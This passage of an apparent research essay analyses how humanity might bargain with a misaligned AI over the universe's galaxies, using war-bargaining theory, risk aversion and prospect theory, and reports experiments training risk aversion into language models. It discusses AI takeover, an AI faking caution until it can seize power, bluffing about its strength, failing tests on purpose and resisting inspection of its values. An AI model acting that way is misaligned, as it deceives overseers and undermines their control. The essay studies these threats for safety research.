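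A CARA agent doesn't have this problem. It values one toss at about $38 and 100 tosses at 100 times as much, or about $3,800, so it prefers the certain money in both cases. Thornley and MacAskill add that its preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. Consistency therefore wouldn't force the AI to abandon its caution, though the AI might change for some other reason, such as further training.

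Greenblatt suggests that humans might benefit if some AIs were risk-neutral or even risk-seeking. These AIs would attempt takeovers that were very likely to fail, and a failed attempt would be much more convincing evidence of danger than an AI that took a payment and revealed its goals. Thornley replies that such an AI would need a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, before it tried. Greenblatt agrees that risk-averse AIs are probably better overall, but doubts that training could make a badly misaligned AI reliably cautious.

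### Training for caution

A reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why developers who could make a superintelligence risk-averse couldn't give it good preferences instead. Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion is easier to achieve, because an AI could want almost anything, such as paperclips, and still be safe to deal with if it was risk-averse enough in resources.

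Thornley and MacAskill also think caution is easy to reward correctly. Developers already train AIs with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high numerical reward. They suggest also paying the AI real money, with each payment set so that its utility is proportional to the reward. With α = 0.01, for example, a reward of 1 might earn $51 and a reward of 2 might earn $161. An AI trained to maximize its expected reward is indifferent between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing. It is therefore indifferent between $51 for certain and an even chance of $161 or nothing, as a CARA agent would be. A risk-neutral agent would much prefer the gamble.

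Developers can offer an AI small prizes in training, but they can't offer it the universe. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned from small prizes carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then gave it choices between a safe option, labelled "Cooperate", and riskier ones with astronomically large prizes.

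| Method | What it involved | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original model | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training on 1,000 worked examples of CARA choices | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in 300 examples the best options were exactly tied | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Training on 600 pairs of answers, with the CARA answer marked as better than the risk-neutral one | 52% |
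| Activation steering | Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran | 39% |

This is a striking amount of carry-over, given that the prizes in the training and test questions differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models from three families. A conference abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly different rates for the first three methods (65%, 67% and 46%). It also reports that the caution partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money.

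But a 70% cooperation rate is far too low for a safeguard. If an AI had ten independent opportunities to rebel and a 70% chance of cooperating at each, it would have only about a 3% chance of cooperating every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't yet consistent enough to rely on.

There is some evidence that the training taught the models a format as well as a preference. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* repeated the three training methods on four newer models, but asked the models to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu. Those trained on the menus often answered in the style of their training examples and put the whole budget on the gamble.

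The same study described a cautious character to a model in plain language, then trained another copy to behave as if it had read the description. On the two Qwen models, the best versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time across the changed formats, compared with 46% to 57% for the older methods. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. One Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles in every question that tested how well its caution matched the target.

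In all four models, this training also increased the preference for sooner rewards over later ones. If that effect carried over to a powerful AI, the AI could value distant galaxies less and have a weaker position in slow negotiations. It could also be less willing to wait for a payment that humans had promised.

### What today's models can tell us

Other studies have measured the risk attitudes that language models have without special training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. This suggests ordinary safety training may push models away from risk neutrality, at least for the economic choices in the study.

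*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with human subjects and with an ideal agent that maximises its expected payoff, and is therefore risk-neutral. It found that attitudes to risk differ between conversational models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If developers trained models to match the ideal agent, they would be teaching them the attitude that makes humans concede more to reach a deal.

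It is also unclear how far a model's answers reflect stable preferences. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told six models the payoffs for answering correctly, answering wrongly and declining to answer. The models failed to use this information rationally whether the risk was high or low. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues) found that models made reasonable choices on behalf of different people in simple cases but did worse in complex ones. If a model's choices don't fit any consistent utility function, we can't use them to infer what share of the universe it would accept.

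These experiments show that training can change how a model chooses between gambles, but they provide much less evidence about a future AI that understands its situation and has goals of its own. Such an AI might pretend to be cautious until it had a real chance of taking over. Thornley and MacAskill accept that rewarding caution in training may well still produce ambitious AIs of this kind, though they think it makes them less likely.

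Even an honest AI could mislead people who tested it only with small sums. Suppose a tenth of its possible utility follows the CARA function in dollars, and the other nine tenths rises linearly with its share of the universe. On small gambles, it would make the same choices as the AI that settles for $394, because the sums are a negligible fraction of the universe. For example, it would take $40 over a coin toss for $100. But if war gave it even odds of winning everything, it would demand 44% of the universe to keep the peace.

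## Would humanity bargain as a risk-averse party?

Small gambles could mislead an AI about humans too. Most evidence of human caution comes from choices about money, which people spend largely on themselves, and nobody has ever chosen between shares of the universe. If humans valued galaxies linearly, the two sides would have almost nothing to gain from a deal.

### Choices over enormous stakes

Salamon mentioned a more relevant test in her talk. The legal scholar Richard Posner describes asking people whether they would rather have a happy life in the United States for certain, or a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years. Apparently most people take the ordinary life. Salamon wouldn't, but she points out that anyone who likes the gamble can imagine worse odds, such as one in 10²⁰, and will probably turn cautious eventually.

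Taken at face value, these answers show extreme caution. A googol years is about 10⁹⁸ times as long as a human life. People who valued years of life by the power function we used for galaxies would refuse the gamble only if their γ was below about 0.01. In a Nash bargain where disagreement leaves both sides with nothing, such humans would get at most about 1% of the universe.

But the question is about one's own life, and someone who refuses to risk it for a longer one might choose differently for a whole civilisation. It's also doubtful that anyone can imagine a googol years well enough to judge reliably. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a series of deals, each offering ten times as many happy years as the last but with a 0.1% lower chance of getting them. Refusing any single deal seems unreasonably timid, but after 50,000 steps the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹, and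 giving up a certain good for that seems reckless. Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment the *Lifespan Dilemma*, based on an argument by Wei Dai, has the same structure. People who see only the two ends of the series prefer the safer long life, while those who go through it one step at a time are drawn to the gamble.

The puzzle is less serious for the cosmic endowment because the endowment is finite. Only 22 tenfold steps separate one star from 10²² stars. Someone who accepted every step would trade one guaranteed star for a 98% chance of the whole endowment, which doesn't seem reckless. The same person could consistently refuse to trade the star for a 10% chance.

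Evidence about income is even harder to extend to galaxies. The bargain with the AI depends on how bad it would be for humanity to end up with nothing, and we can't learn that by comparing richer and poorer people. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. If that rule held all the way down to zero, having nothing would be infinitely bad, and humans should accept any share, however small, to avoid the slightest risk of it. That conclusion is so extreme that it probably comes from the formula rather than from anything about people.

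Thornley and MacAskill suggest in *Risk-Averse AIs* that risk aversion is plausibly a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. That would be evidence that humans are risk-averse when the stakes are large, but most people also have no chance of succeeding and would think it wrong to try.

The risk-weighted caution described earlier could also lead humans to settle for less than half of the galaxies, even if they valued each one equally. According to *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, most people would think it permissible to choose 30 units of a good for certain over a 50% chance of 100 units, even if each extra unit added the same utility.

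### Humans who want every galaxy

Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, so they value each further galaxy as much as the last if it can support as many happy lives. They are rare today, but Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to expect linear values like theirs to become more important. What people want for themselves usually has rapidly diminishing returns, while what they want for others has returns that diminish more slowly or not at all. As people get much richer, they should therefore spend more of each additional dollar on whatever has the slowest diminishing returns.

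Those preferences need not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Wealth hasn't had much of this effect so far. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion that their wealth of about $16 trillion would yield at a 5% return.

*All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an informal introduction to these types of utility function, guesses that human utility across its whole range is "probably convex at first, concave for a while, then linear at the extremes". Each extra unit adds more utility than the last on a convex stretch of the curve and less on a concave one.

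If the guess about the top of the curve is right, humanity's bargaining position depends on what it has already secured. Suppose 40% of human utility comes from goods that a tiny share of the universe can provide, and the rest rises linearly with humanity's share. If both sides get nothing when they disagree, humans get a sixth of the universe under Nash's solution. If the basic goods are safe even when talks fail, humans get half, because they have much less to lose. Forethought makes a similar point about timing, arguing that people who bargain while they are poor may settle for the goods they need most, whereas people who are already very rich will be harder to satisfy.

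### Dividing the human share

People with linear values and people with satiable values can share resources with little loss to either group. In Forethought's example, most people hold fairly common-sense moral views, which a flourishing Milky Way would satisfy almost completely, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy, each group gets nearly the best possible future by its own standards.

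The same split works within whatever share humans get from the AI. In the running example, that share is about 38%, or 7.6 billion galaxies, roughly one for every person now alive. If satiable people kept a thousand of them, linear people would lose about one part in 8 million of that share. Forethought notes that groups can also gain from trade because they care differently about location, time and risk. Satiable people could take a fixed number of nearby galaxies, leaving the distant and uncertain remainder to linear people.

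Forethought expects two linear groups to gain little from trade unless the same resources can serve both. For example, a society that is both blissful and wise would please people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom. A total utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would have trouble finding such an overlap, because matter used for paperclips can't also be used for happy minds.

An AI could exploit these differences. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a war, war would destroy nothing, and the AI offers humans 20% of the universe. Satiable people should accept, since the offer gives them everything they want and war gives them only a 50% chance of it. Linear people should refuse, because war is worth half the universe to them. Satiable people couldn't win them over even by giving them all 20%, so humanity's answer would depend on which group was in charge.

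People with linear preferences also could not insure people with satiable preferences against defeat. They could promise to give them a fixed number of galaxies even if the endowment turned out smaller than expected, but after a lost war they would have nothing to give.

People who can act together may also want more than they would separately. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that when more people share power, they can gain more by jointly funding things they all care about. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each person values a galaxy at 1 if it serves their private purposes and at 0.001 if it serves a cause that everyone supports. Acting alone, each keeps their galaxy for private use. If they all agree to contribute, each gives up 1 and gains 1,000. Humans who could arrange this, perhaps through taxes, would have a use for far more galaxies than they would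 want for private purposes alone.

### A bet on a larger universe

Wei Dai, who writes on ethics and decision theory, has suggested that total utilitarians might have reason to give up their claim to our universe altogether. He summarises the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. With illustrative numbers, it goes like this:

1. Before anyone knows how large the universe is, it might be as small as it looks or a trillion times larger.
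2. People with satiable values would be content with a small part of either. To a total utilitarian, 1% of the larger universe is worth ten billion times as much as the whole of the smaller one.
3. Both therefore gain from a bet. If the universe is small, satiable people control it, and if it is large, total utilitarians get a larger part of it than they otherwise would.
4. The universe turns out to be small. Nobody actually made the bet, but perhaps it is rational to behave as if they had.

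If humans accepted this, they would bargain with the AI as a purely satiable party. Dai grants that a total utilitarian may not be persuaded. An agreement that nobody made binds only people who think they should follow the plan they would have chosen before they learned the facts, which is a controversial view in decision theory.

A real bet would avoid this problem. The parties could still bet on whether dark energy will weaken, which could keep far more galaxies within reach. Total utilitarians could give up part of the known endowment now in return for most of anything beyond it. But a linear AI should want the same bet, and it might offer satiable humans a larger share of the known endowment in return for nearly everything beyond it.

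### Gambling to avoid a loss

People who avoid risk when choosing between gains often gamble when choosing between losses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this pattern in prospect theory. In their theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

Butler (2007), in *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, added this psychology to Fearon's model of war. He considered four types of reference point: one based on each side's power, an equal split, versions of the status quo, and an extreme one he calls "I-want-it-all". Each type led to different bargaining behaviour, and Butler showed that talks can fail even when both sides have complete information.

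As a simplified example, suppose humans value a gain at the square root of its size, and a loss hurts them twice as much as an equal gain would please them. Suppose also that each side is equally likely to win a war and that war destroys nothing.

| Share that humans treat as their starting point | Smallest share they would accept |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| Half the universe | about 47% |
| The whole universe | 75% |

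A linear AI needs at least 50% in this case. Humans who see the whole universe as theirs need 75%, so no division satisfies both, even though both sides agree about the odds and would keep their promises. To these humans, an offer of 60% is a certain loss of 40%, with a value of −2 × √0.4, or −1.26. War is an even chance of losing everything or nothing, with a value of −1. They choose war because losing the second half of the universe hurts them less than losing the first. The extra weight on losses doesn't affect their choice, since every option in the bottom row is a loss.

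In other situations, the extra weight people give to losses makes them more willing to concede. Shalev extended Nash's bargaining solution to loss-averse people and found that the less loss-averse party gets the larger share. An AI without loss aversion would therefore have an advantage over humans.

Humans own no other galaxies today, so their natural starting point is Earth and not much else. From there, every galaxy is a gain and defeat is a terrible loss, which should make them cautious. They would be more likely to gamble if the AI demanded something they already held, such as control of Earth, or if they had come to think of the universe as their inheritance. (Calling it an endowment may encourage them to.)

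This gives both sides a reason to divide the galaxies before anyone settles them. *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* uses the theory to explain why it is easier to deter people from acting than to compel them to act. Keeping humans out of galaxies they have never visited should be easier than making them leave ones they live in. These conclusions are uncertain because much of the evidence for prospect theory comes from individuals making modest gambles, and because in the example the choice of reference point can decide whether there is peace or war.

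### A share too small to keep

Humans may need some minimum share of resources to survive securely. Below that minimum, each extra galaxy could be worth more than the last because it brings them closer to safety, so their utility curve would be convex there.

One star would give humans enough energy to live on, but they might need much more to be safe from an AI that owns everything else. They would need a sixth of the universe at Stone's 1:5 ratio of defending to attacking energy, and about 5% at his most optimistic ratio, 1:20. Both figures are probably too high, because an AI couldn't concentrate the energy of billions of distant galaxies in one place.

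Suppose humans nevertheless believe that they will eventually lose any share smaller than a sixth. If each side is equally likely to win a war that destroys nothing, humans with γ = 0.1 would accept a share of 0.1% without this belief. With it, they insist on 16.7%, so the most the AI can get falls from 99.9% to 83.3%. Humans with γ = 0.5 are unaffected because they already required at least 25%.

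The same threshold can rule out peace when humans are weak. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war, it won't accept less than 90% of the universe, which leaves humans at most 10%. If humans were sure they would later lose that share, they would rather fight for a one-in-ten chance of winning everything. But they would have to be very pessimistic about keeping a tenth of the universe, because it has a utility of 0.79 for humans with γ = 0.1. They should accept it if they think they have more than about a 13% chance of keeping it.

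A lottery could help the two sides even if humans were certain that they would not keep a small share. If humans had just under a 60% chance of getting a sixth of the universe and otherwise got nothing, the AI would still get slightly more than 90% on average. Humans would be about six times as likely to end up safe as if they fought. A reader of *All About Concave and Convex Agents* proposed a similar lottery for an AI that would risk everything it had for a little more. Like Powell's lottery, it would fail if the loser refused to honour the result.

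### Whether a small, secure share is a good outcome

Suppose instead that the AI offers humans the Milky Way, guarantees their security there, and keeps everything else. People who want long and happy lives for themselves and their descendants would get nearly everything they care about. For a total utilitarian who sees no value in what the AI will build, this outcome is almost as bad as extinction, because humans would have only one galaxy out of 20 billion. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of winning the whole universe would be worth 20 times as much to that utilitarian.

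Both judgements depend on what happens in the AI's galaxies. A total utilitarian counts well-being wherever it occurs, so little would be lost if the AI filled its share with happy minds. If the AI created great suffering there, even people who wanted only one galaxy for themselves might think the deal was bad. Forethought points out that many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones. On such views, using even a small fraction of the universe to carry out threats could cancel most of the future's value.

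People who aren't sure which values are right could give each some weight. If we score both kinds of value from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole universe, a tiny secure share scores 1 on satiable values and almost 0 on linear ones. That share is better than a costless war if the weight on satiable values exceeds humanity's chance of winning. Someone who gave satiable values 60% weight would take the Milky Way over an evenly matched war. A total utilitarian could object that this scoring leaves out how much more is at stake if linear values are right, and there is no agreed way to compare the two.

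Forethought thinks we should aim to give easily satisfied values the small share they need, because doing so takes so few resources. But if only people with such values negotiated with the AI, they would have little reason to ask for more. Holding out for 1% of the universe instead of one galaxy would gain them almost nothing and might increase the risk of war, but it could gain humans with linear values another 200 million galaxies.

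## When odds and preferences are hidden

The bargaining model assumes that both sides know the AI's chance of winning and how much each wants the galaxies. In practice, an AI would probably know more than humans about its own strength and goals. It would also get a better deal if humans overestimated its strength or how much it wants resources. Two rational parties can then go to war even though both would have preferred some division to fighting.

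### Disagreement about who would win

Fearon returns to the two players who divide $100 and can fight at a cost of $20 each. If each is sure of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, so no split of $100 can satisfy both.

When humans are risk-averse, they and the AI can disagree more about the odds of winning a war and still reach a deal. Suppose humans think the odds are even and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Humans with linear utility insist on at least 45% of the prize, so no deal is possible if a linear AI puts its own chance of winning above 61%. Risk-averse humans with γ = 0.5 would accept 22.5%, so a deal remains possible until the AI's estimate passes 86%. If war destroyed nothing, these limits on the AI's estimate would be 50% and 75%.

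Fearon considers three reasons states' estimates differ. National pride may bias leaders, analysts may reach different conclusions about a complicated question, or one side may know something the other doesn't. Only the last is compatible with full rationality. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that rational agents with the same information should reach the same probability. Robert Aumann added that such agents can't openly "agree to disagree", because each would treat the other's estimate as evidence. So if the AI and humans pooled what they knew, they should agree on *p*.

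Each side gains by misleading the other. If humans offered more to an AI that claimed to be strong, every AI would make that claim, and humans would learn nothing from it.

Proving one's strength can also reduce it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI would face the same problem if its strength depended on something that humans could counter once they knew about it.

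An action can be more convincing than a claim if a weaker party wouldn't dare to take it. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops. But such actions often convince because they risk war, so a rational state may run a real risk of war to show that it is willing to fight.

### Would better forecasting help?

Goldstein gives seven reasons humans would struggle to estimate an AI's chance of winning. Benchmark scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a war, no war between humans and AIs has ever happened, and the fighting might be over information rather than territory. Weapons that work on people may not work on machines. Humans have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals, AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, and they may make decisions far faster than people.

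As Goldstein recognises, these problems don't by themselves make the two sides disagree. In the bargaining model, uncertainty that both sides share doesn't prevent a deal. Suppose both think the AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be 22% or 67%, so both treat it as about 44%. If both value resources linearly and war would destroy a tenth of the prize, they both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 50% to war.

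An AI that forecasts well could make matters worse by working out which of the two figures is right when humans can't. It would then have private information about something neither side knew before.

Goldstein gives three further reasons to expect disagreement, and good forecasting by the AI would remove only part of the first:

- **Different methods.** Humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same data. If the AI had an excellent record on questions that humans could check, they would have reason to trust its methods. They would still have to doubt its honesty about its own strength.
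- **Human overconfidence.** People who think that AIs can never be more than docile servants may put their own chance of victory at 100%. If the odds were really even and war would destroy a tenth of the prize, these people would demand 90% and a linear AI would demand 45%. The AI's skill wouldn't correct their mistake unless they listened to it.
- **Bluffing.** Either side may exaggerate its chances. Goldstein expects bluffs to have an unusually large effect here because humans start out so uncertain about what the AI can do.

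### One offer to an AI of unknown strength

This example shows how much human caution matters when only the AI knows its strength. A risk-neutral AI is either weak, with a 22% chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 67% chance. War would destroy a tenth of the prize, so the smallest share the AI would accept instead of fighting is about 20% if it is weak and 60% if it is strong. Humans make one final offer.

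If humans offer the AI 60% of the prize, both a weak and a strong AI accept, and humans keep 40%. If they offer 20%, a weak AI accepts and humans keep 80%, but a strong AI fights. Humans then win a third of the time and keep nine tenths of the prize when they do, which is 30% on average.

Humans with linear utility should risk the low offer unless the AI is at least 80% likely to be strong. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* gives the general rule that the threshold is the gap between the two reservation shares, divided by that gap plus the total cost of war. Here it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If war destroyed almost nothing, linear humans would make the low offer unless they were practically certain that the AI was strong.

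Cautious humans concede much sooner:

| Human exponent γ | Chance of a strong AI at which humans offer 60% (*d* = 0.1) | The same if war destroys nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 11% |

(In the last column, the AI's odds are slightly lower, so that its reservation shares stay at 20% and 60%.)

Suppose the AI is 30% likely to be strong. Linear humans offer 20%, fight 30% of the time and end up with 65% of the universe on average. Humans with γ = 0.1 offer 60%, never fight and keep 40%. They give up 25 percentage points on average for peace, and 70% of the time the AI would have settled for 20%. They still prefer this, because the linear humans' gamble is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 9%.

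An obvious weakness of this model is that humans can't make another offer. Once the AI refuses 20%, humans know that it is strong, and even linear humans would rather give it 60% than fight. The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue that standard models produce war only because they arbitrarily prevent the parties from avoiding it at the last moment. Slantchev and Tarar reject this criticism, pointing out that Fey and Ramsay's own models rule out war by letting either side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight.

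If refusing 20% led to a second offer of 60%, a weak AI would refuse the 20% just as a strong one would, so humans would learn nothing from the refusal. Delay wouldn't reliably expose a weak AI either, because a patient AI would be willing to wait whether it was weak or strong.

Better negotiation rules can't always solve this. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in their survey of the theory, *Causes of War*, that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when military strength is private information. In the example, if a procedure always ended in peace, a weak AI could copy a strong one, so humans would have to give up 60% whichever they faced. If the AI is 30% likely to be strong, linear humans can expect 58% from going to war, so they would never agree to keep 40%. Humans with γ = 0.1 would agree, since they prefer a certain 40% even to a war against an AI they know is weak.

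### Whether the balance of power matters

If both sides value resources linearly, the AI's strength may not affect the chance of war. Suppose humans know the AI's chance of winning, *p*, but not how bad fighting itself would be for the AI. Each extra percentage point of *p* raises the share that the AI demands by one point. It also lowers what humans expect from war by one point, so they raise their offer by the same amount, and the chance that the AI refuses stays the same.

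Suppose humans offer the AI *p* − *t*, where a larger *t* means a more aggressive offer. The AI refuses if its cost of fighting is less than *t*. Peace gives humans 1 − *p* + *t*, and war gives them 1 − *p* minus their own costs. Since 1 − *p* appears in both, it has no effect on the best choice of *t*.

The two effects no longer cancel when humans are risk-averse. In the example below, the AI's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, and war costs humans 0.05 units of utility.

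| AI's chance of winning | Chance of war, linear humans | Chance of war, humans with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.5% | about 3% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | about 6% |

Risk-averse humans gain the most from avoiding war when its outcome is very uncertain, so at even odds they offer enough to satisfy any AI. In this example, strengthening the weaker side makes war less likely, even though that side then demands more.

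Even when both sides are risk-neutral, the effects cancel only if one side's gain from a change in power exactly matches the other's loss. The gain and loss may differ if each side can choose how much to spend on fighting. Evenly matched opponents then spend the most, so war is most wasteful at even odds and can also be least likely there.

### Hiding how much one wants

An AI could also mislead humans about its attitude to risk. In the running example, with even odds and a tenth of the prize lost in a war, a linear AI accepts no less than 45% of the prize. A more cautious AI would settle for less, so it gains by pretending to be linear.

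Thornley and MacAskill's CARA AI, whose utility never exceeds 1, would settle for about $69 at even odds if it trusted humans completely. That payment gives it a utility of only 0.5, so it could nearly double its utility by convincing humans that its utility was linear. Humans can remove most of this temptation cheaply by paying it $1,000. That would give it a utility of 0.99995, so it wouldn't bluff if doing so had more than about a one-in-11,000 chance of causing a war.

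But humans would still have to worry that the AI really was linear and would reject $1,000. Baliga and Sjöström show that hidden preferences are easier to deal with than hidden strength. If everyone knows the odds, both sides prefer the proportional split described earlier to war, even if neither knows exactly how risk-averse the other is. At even odds, humans could secure peace by offering half the universe, but they might be giving it to an AI that would have accepted $1,000.

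Humans could instead let the AI choose between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of slightly more than 90% of the universe. A satiable AI would take the money, while a linear AI would take the gamble, which is slightly better for it than war. If humans have γ = 0.5 and think the AI is more than about 24% likely to be satiable, they should prefer this approach to offering every AI 45% of the universe. But if the AI turned out to be linear, humans would face an even chance of keeping only about a tenth of the universe. The approach also assumes that the AI would accept the result if it lost the gamble.

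Humans can also hide how risk-averse they are. In the running example, linear humans need 45% and humans with γ = 0.1 need less than a thousandth. If the AI makes the final offer and thinks humans are more than about 18% likely to be the cautious kind, it does better on average by offering the tiny share and risking war if they turn out to be linear. The possibility that humans are cautious can therefore cause war when the AI makes the offer, even though caution prevents war when humans make it.

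Fearon notes that states sometimes fight to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Humans who expected to bargain with many AIs might have the same reason to conceal their caution in the first dispute. Hiding it would be difficult because an AI could learn a lot about human attitudes from public records.

### When it pays to seem cautious

In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne finds a case where bargainers gain by seeming more risk-averse than they are. Two people can start producing something valuable once they agree how to divide it, but neither knows how risk-averse the other is. Each demands a share. If the demands are incompatible, each can only hold out or accept the other's, while the time left for production runs down.

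Holding out is a gamble because it sacrifices time for a chance that the other person will give in. A cautious person will take that gamble only if the chance is high. In equilibrium, each side must be just willing to keep waiting, so people give in faster when their opponent looks cautious. A bold person who passes as cautious therefore benefits from faster concessions.

For example, suppose each side demands 90% and utility is (share × remaining time)^γ. Someone whose opponent has γ = 0.5 then gives in at twice the rate of someone whose opponent has linear utility (γ = 1).

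The contrast with the earlier results comes from three assumptions:

- **Nobody can start a war.** Holding out costs only time, so there is no gamble over the whole prize to lower a cautious party's reservation share.
- **Demands are rigid.** When Osborne lets people choose an opening demand, they have only two options and can't adjust their choice later. In the earlier examples, humans could fit the offer to what they believed about the AI.
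- **The bargainers come from two separate groups.** If everyone comes from a single population, Osborne finds that greater risk aversion among potential opponents helps the bolder people, as in Nash's theory. If there are two populations, greater risk aversion in one harms the bolder members of the other.

Humans and AIs are clearly two populations, but the other two assumptions fit them less well. For a patient AI, the risk that talks end in war matters far more than delay, so it should usually want to seem risk-neutral. Its incentives could change if both sides were too well defended to be attacked and the dispute became a test of who would give in first. Humans therefore can't trust what an AI says about its attitude to risk, whether it claims to be cautious or bold.

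### Measuring strength and inspecting values

To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein suggests better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how AI systems work internally, wargames, and AIs that analyse data in ways similar to human reasoning.

Tests should work best against an AI that exaggerates its strength, because it can't easily pass a test that is beyond its ability. They are less useful if the AI wants to seem weak, since it can fail on purpose. Fearon notes that states sometimes hide their strength because revealing it would leave them vulnerable or make a first strike less likely to succeed.

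A test also has to be accurate enough to change what humans do. Suppose again that the AI is 30% likely to be strong, and that a strong AI always passes. If a weak AI passes 10% of the time, an AI that passes is 81% likely to be strong. Linear humans then offer 60% to an AI that passes and 20% to one that fails, and war never happens. If a weak AI passes 20% of the time, an AI that passes is only 68% likely to be strong. Linear humans still offer 20% whether or not the AI passes, and the chance of war stays at 30%.

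Humans with γ = 0.1 would benefit even from the less accurate test. They wouldn't have fought without it either, but it would let them safely make the low offer to an AI that failed, which would raise their average share from 40% to about 62%.

Inspecting an AI's values could save even more, since humans might learn whether they need to offer $1,000 or nearly half the universe. But if humans know the AI's reservation share and make the final offer, the AI will get little more than that share, so it has a reason to resist inspection unless humans promise to be more generous. Humans could also run copies of the AI to see which offers they accept, but an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to refuse low offers in every copy.

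### Contests in place of war

The two sides could also agree to a substitute for war, such as a simulated conflict or a real one over a small part of the prize. A real contest over 1% of the galaxies couldn't happen until both sides had expanded into space, so a simulation seems more useful at the start.

A single simulated war in which the winner took everything would be no better for cautious humans than a lottery. They would do better to estimate the AI's strength from several contests and divide the galaxies accordingly. In ten independent contests with the same odds as a real war, the strong AI from the earlier example would win at least five 92% of the time, while the weak one would do so only 5% of the time. Suppose linear humans offered 60% to an AI that won at least five and 20% to one that won fewer. If the AI was 30% likely to be strong, the chance of war would fall from 30% to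 about 2%.

Both sides would have a reason to try hard, since a better result would bring a larger share. It would be harder to make the contests resemble a war that nobody has ever fought. If the simulation left out something important, each side might still think it would do better in a real war.

The AI must also want to take part in the contest. A weak AI gains nothing by revealing its weakness, but refusing would suggest that it was weak. A strong AI can expect 60% from a war, so it gains nothing from a contest that leads to an offer of exactly 60%. Linear humans could promise it 62% if it did well enough, and they would keep 38%, which is more than the 30% they could expect from a war with it.

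Even then, the AI might hold back its best methods, because humans could prepare for anything they saw in the simulation. Humans could try to solve this by promising in advance to give the AI the share its strength justified before it revealed those methods. The AI should accept only if it expects humans to keep the promise after the reveal has removed its advantage.

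## Deals that neither side can enforce

Suppose the AI and humans know everything that matters about each other, including the odds of each side winning a war and how much each wants galaxies. They may still fight, even though both see many divisions that they prefer to war, because nothing forces either side to keep to a division it has agreed to. States have this problem because no government above them can enforce their treaties. An AI with a real chance of defeating humanity would have it too, since no court could compel it to keep a promise.

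Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some deals to war, but at least one side would later have a reason to break them, so the other won't rely on them. He compares it to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been shot in the back can't retaliate.

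An advantage to striking first can create the same problem in war. Suppose whichever side attacks first has a 60% chance of winning, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. The AI will then keep the peace only if it gets at least 54% of the prize, its expected share from a surprise attack. Humans with linear utility also need 54%, so no division stops both sides from attacking. Humans with γ = 0.5 need only about 32%, so many divisions would keep the peace.

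Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before then. He thinks these advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by shrinking the set of deals that both sides would keep.

### A rival that is growing stronger

Fearon considers preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one that is still weak, a more common danger. The rising side wants to avoid this, so it would like to promise to make only modest demands later. But once it is strong, it can demand more, and the declining side will do better by giving in than by fighting. The declining side can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the promise. Fearon stresses that the declining side may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept,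 even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later.

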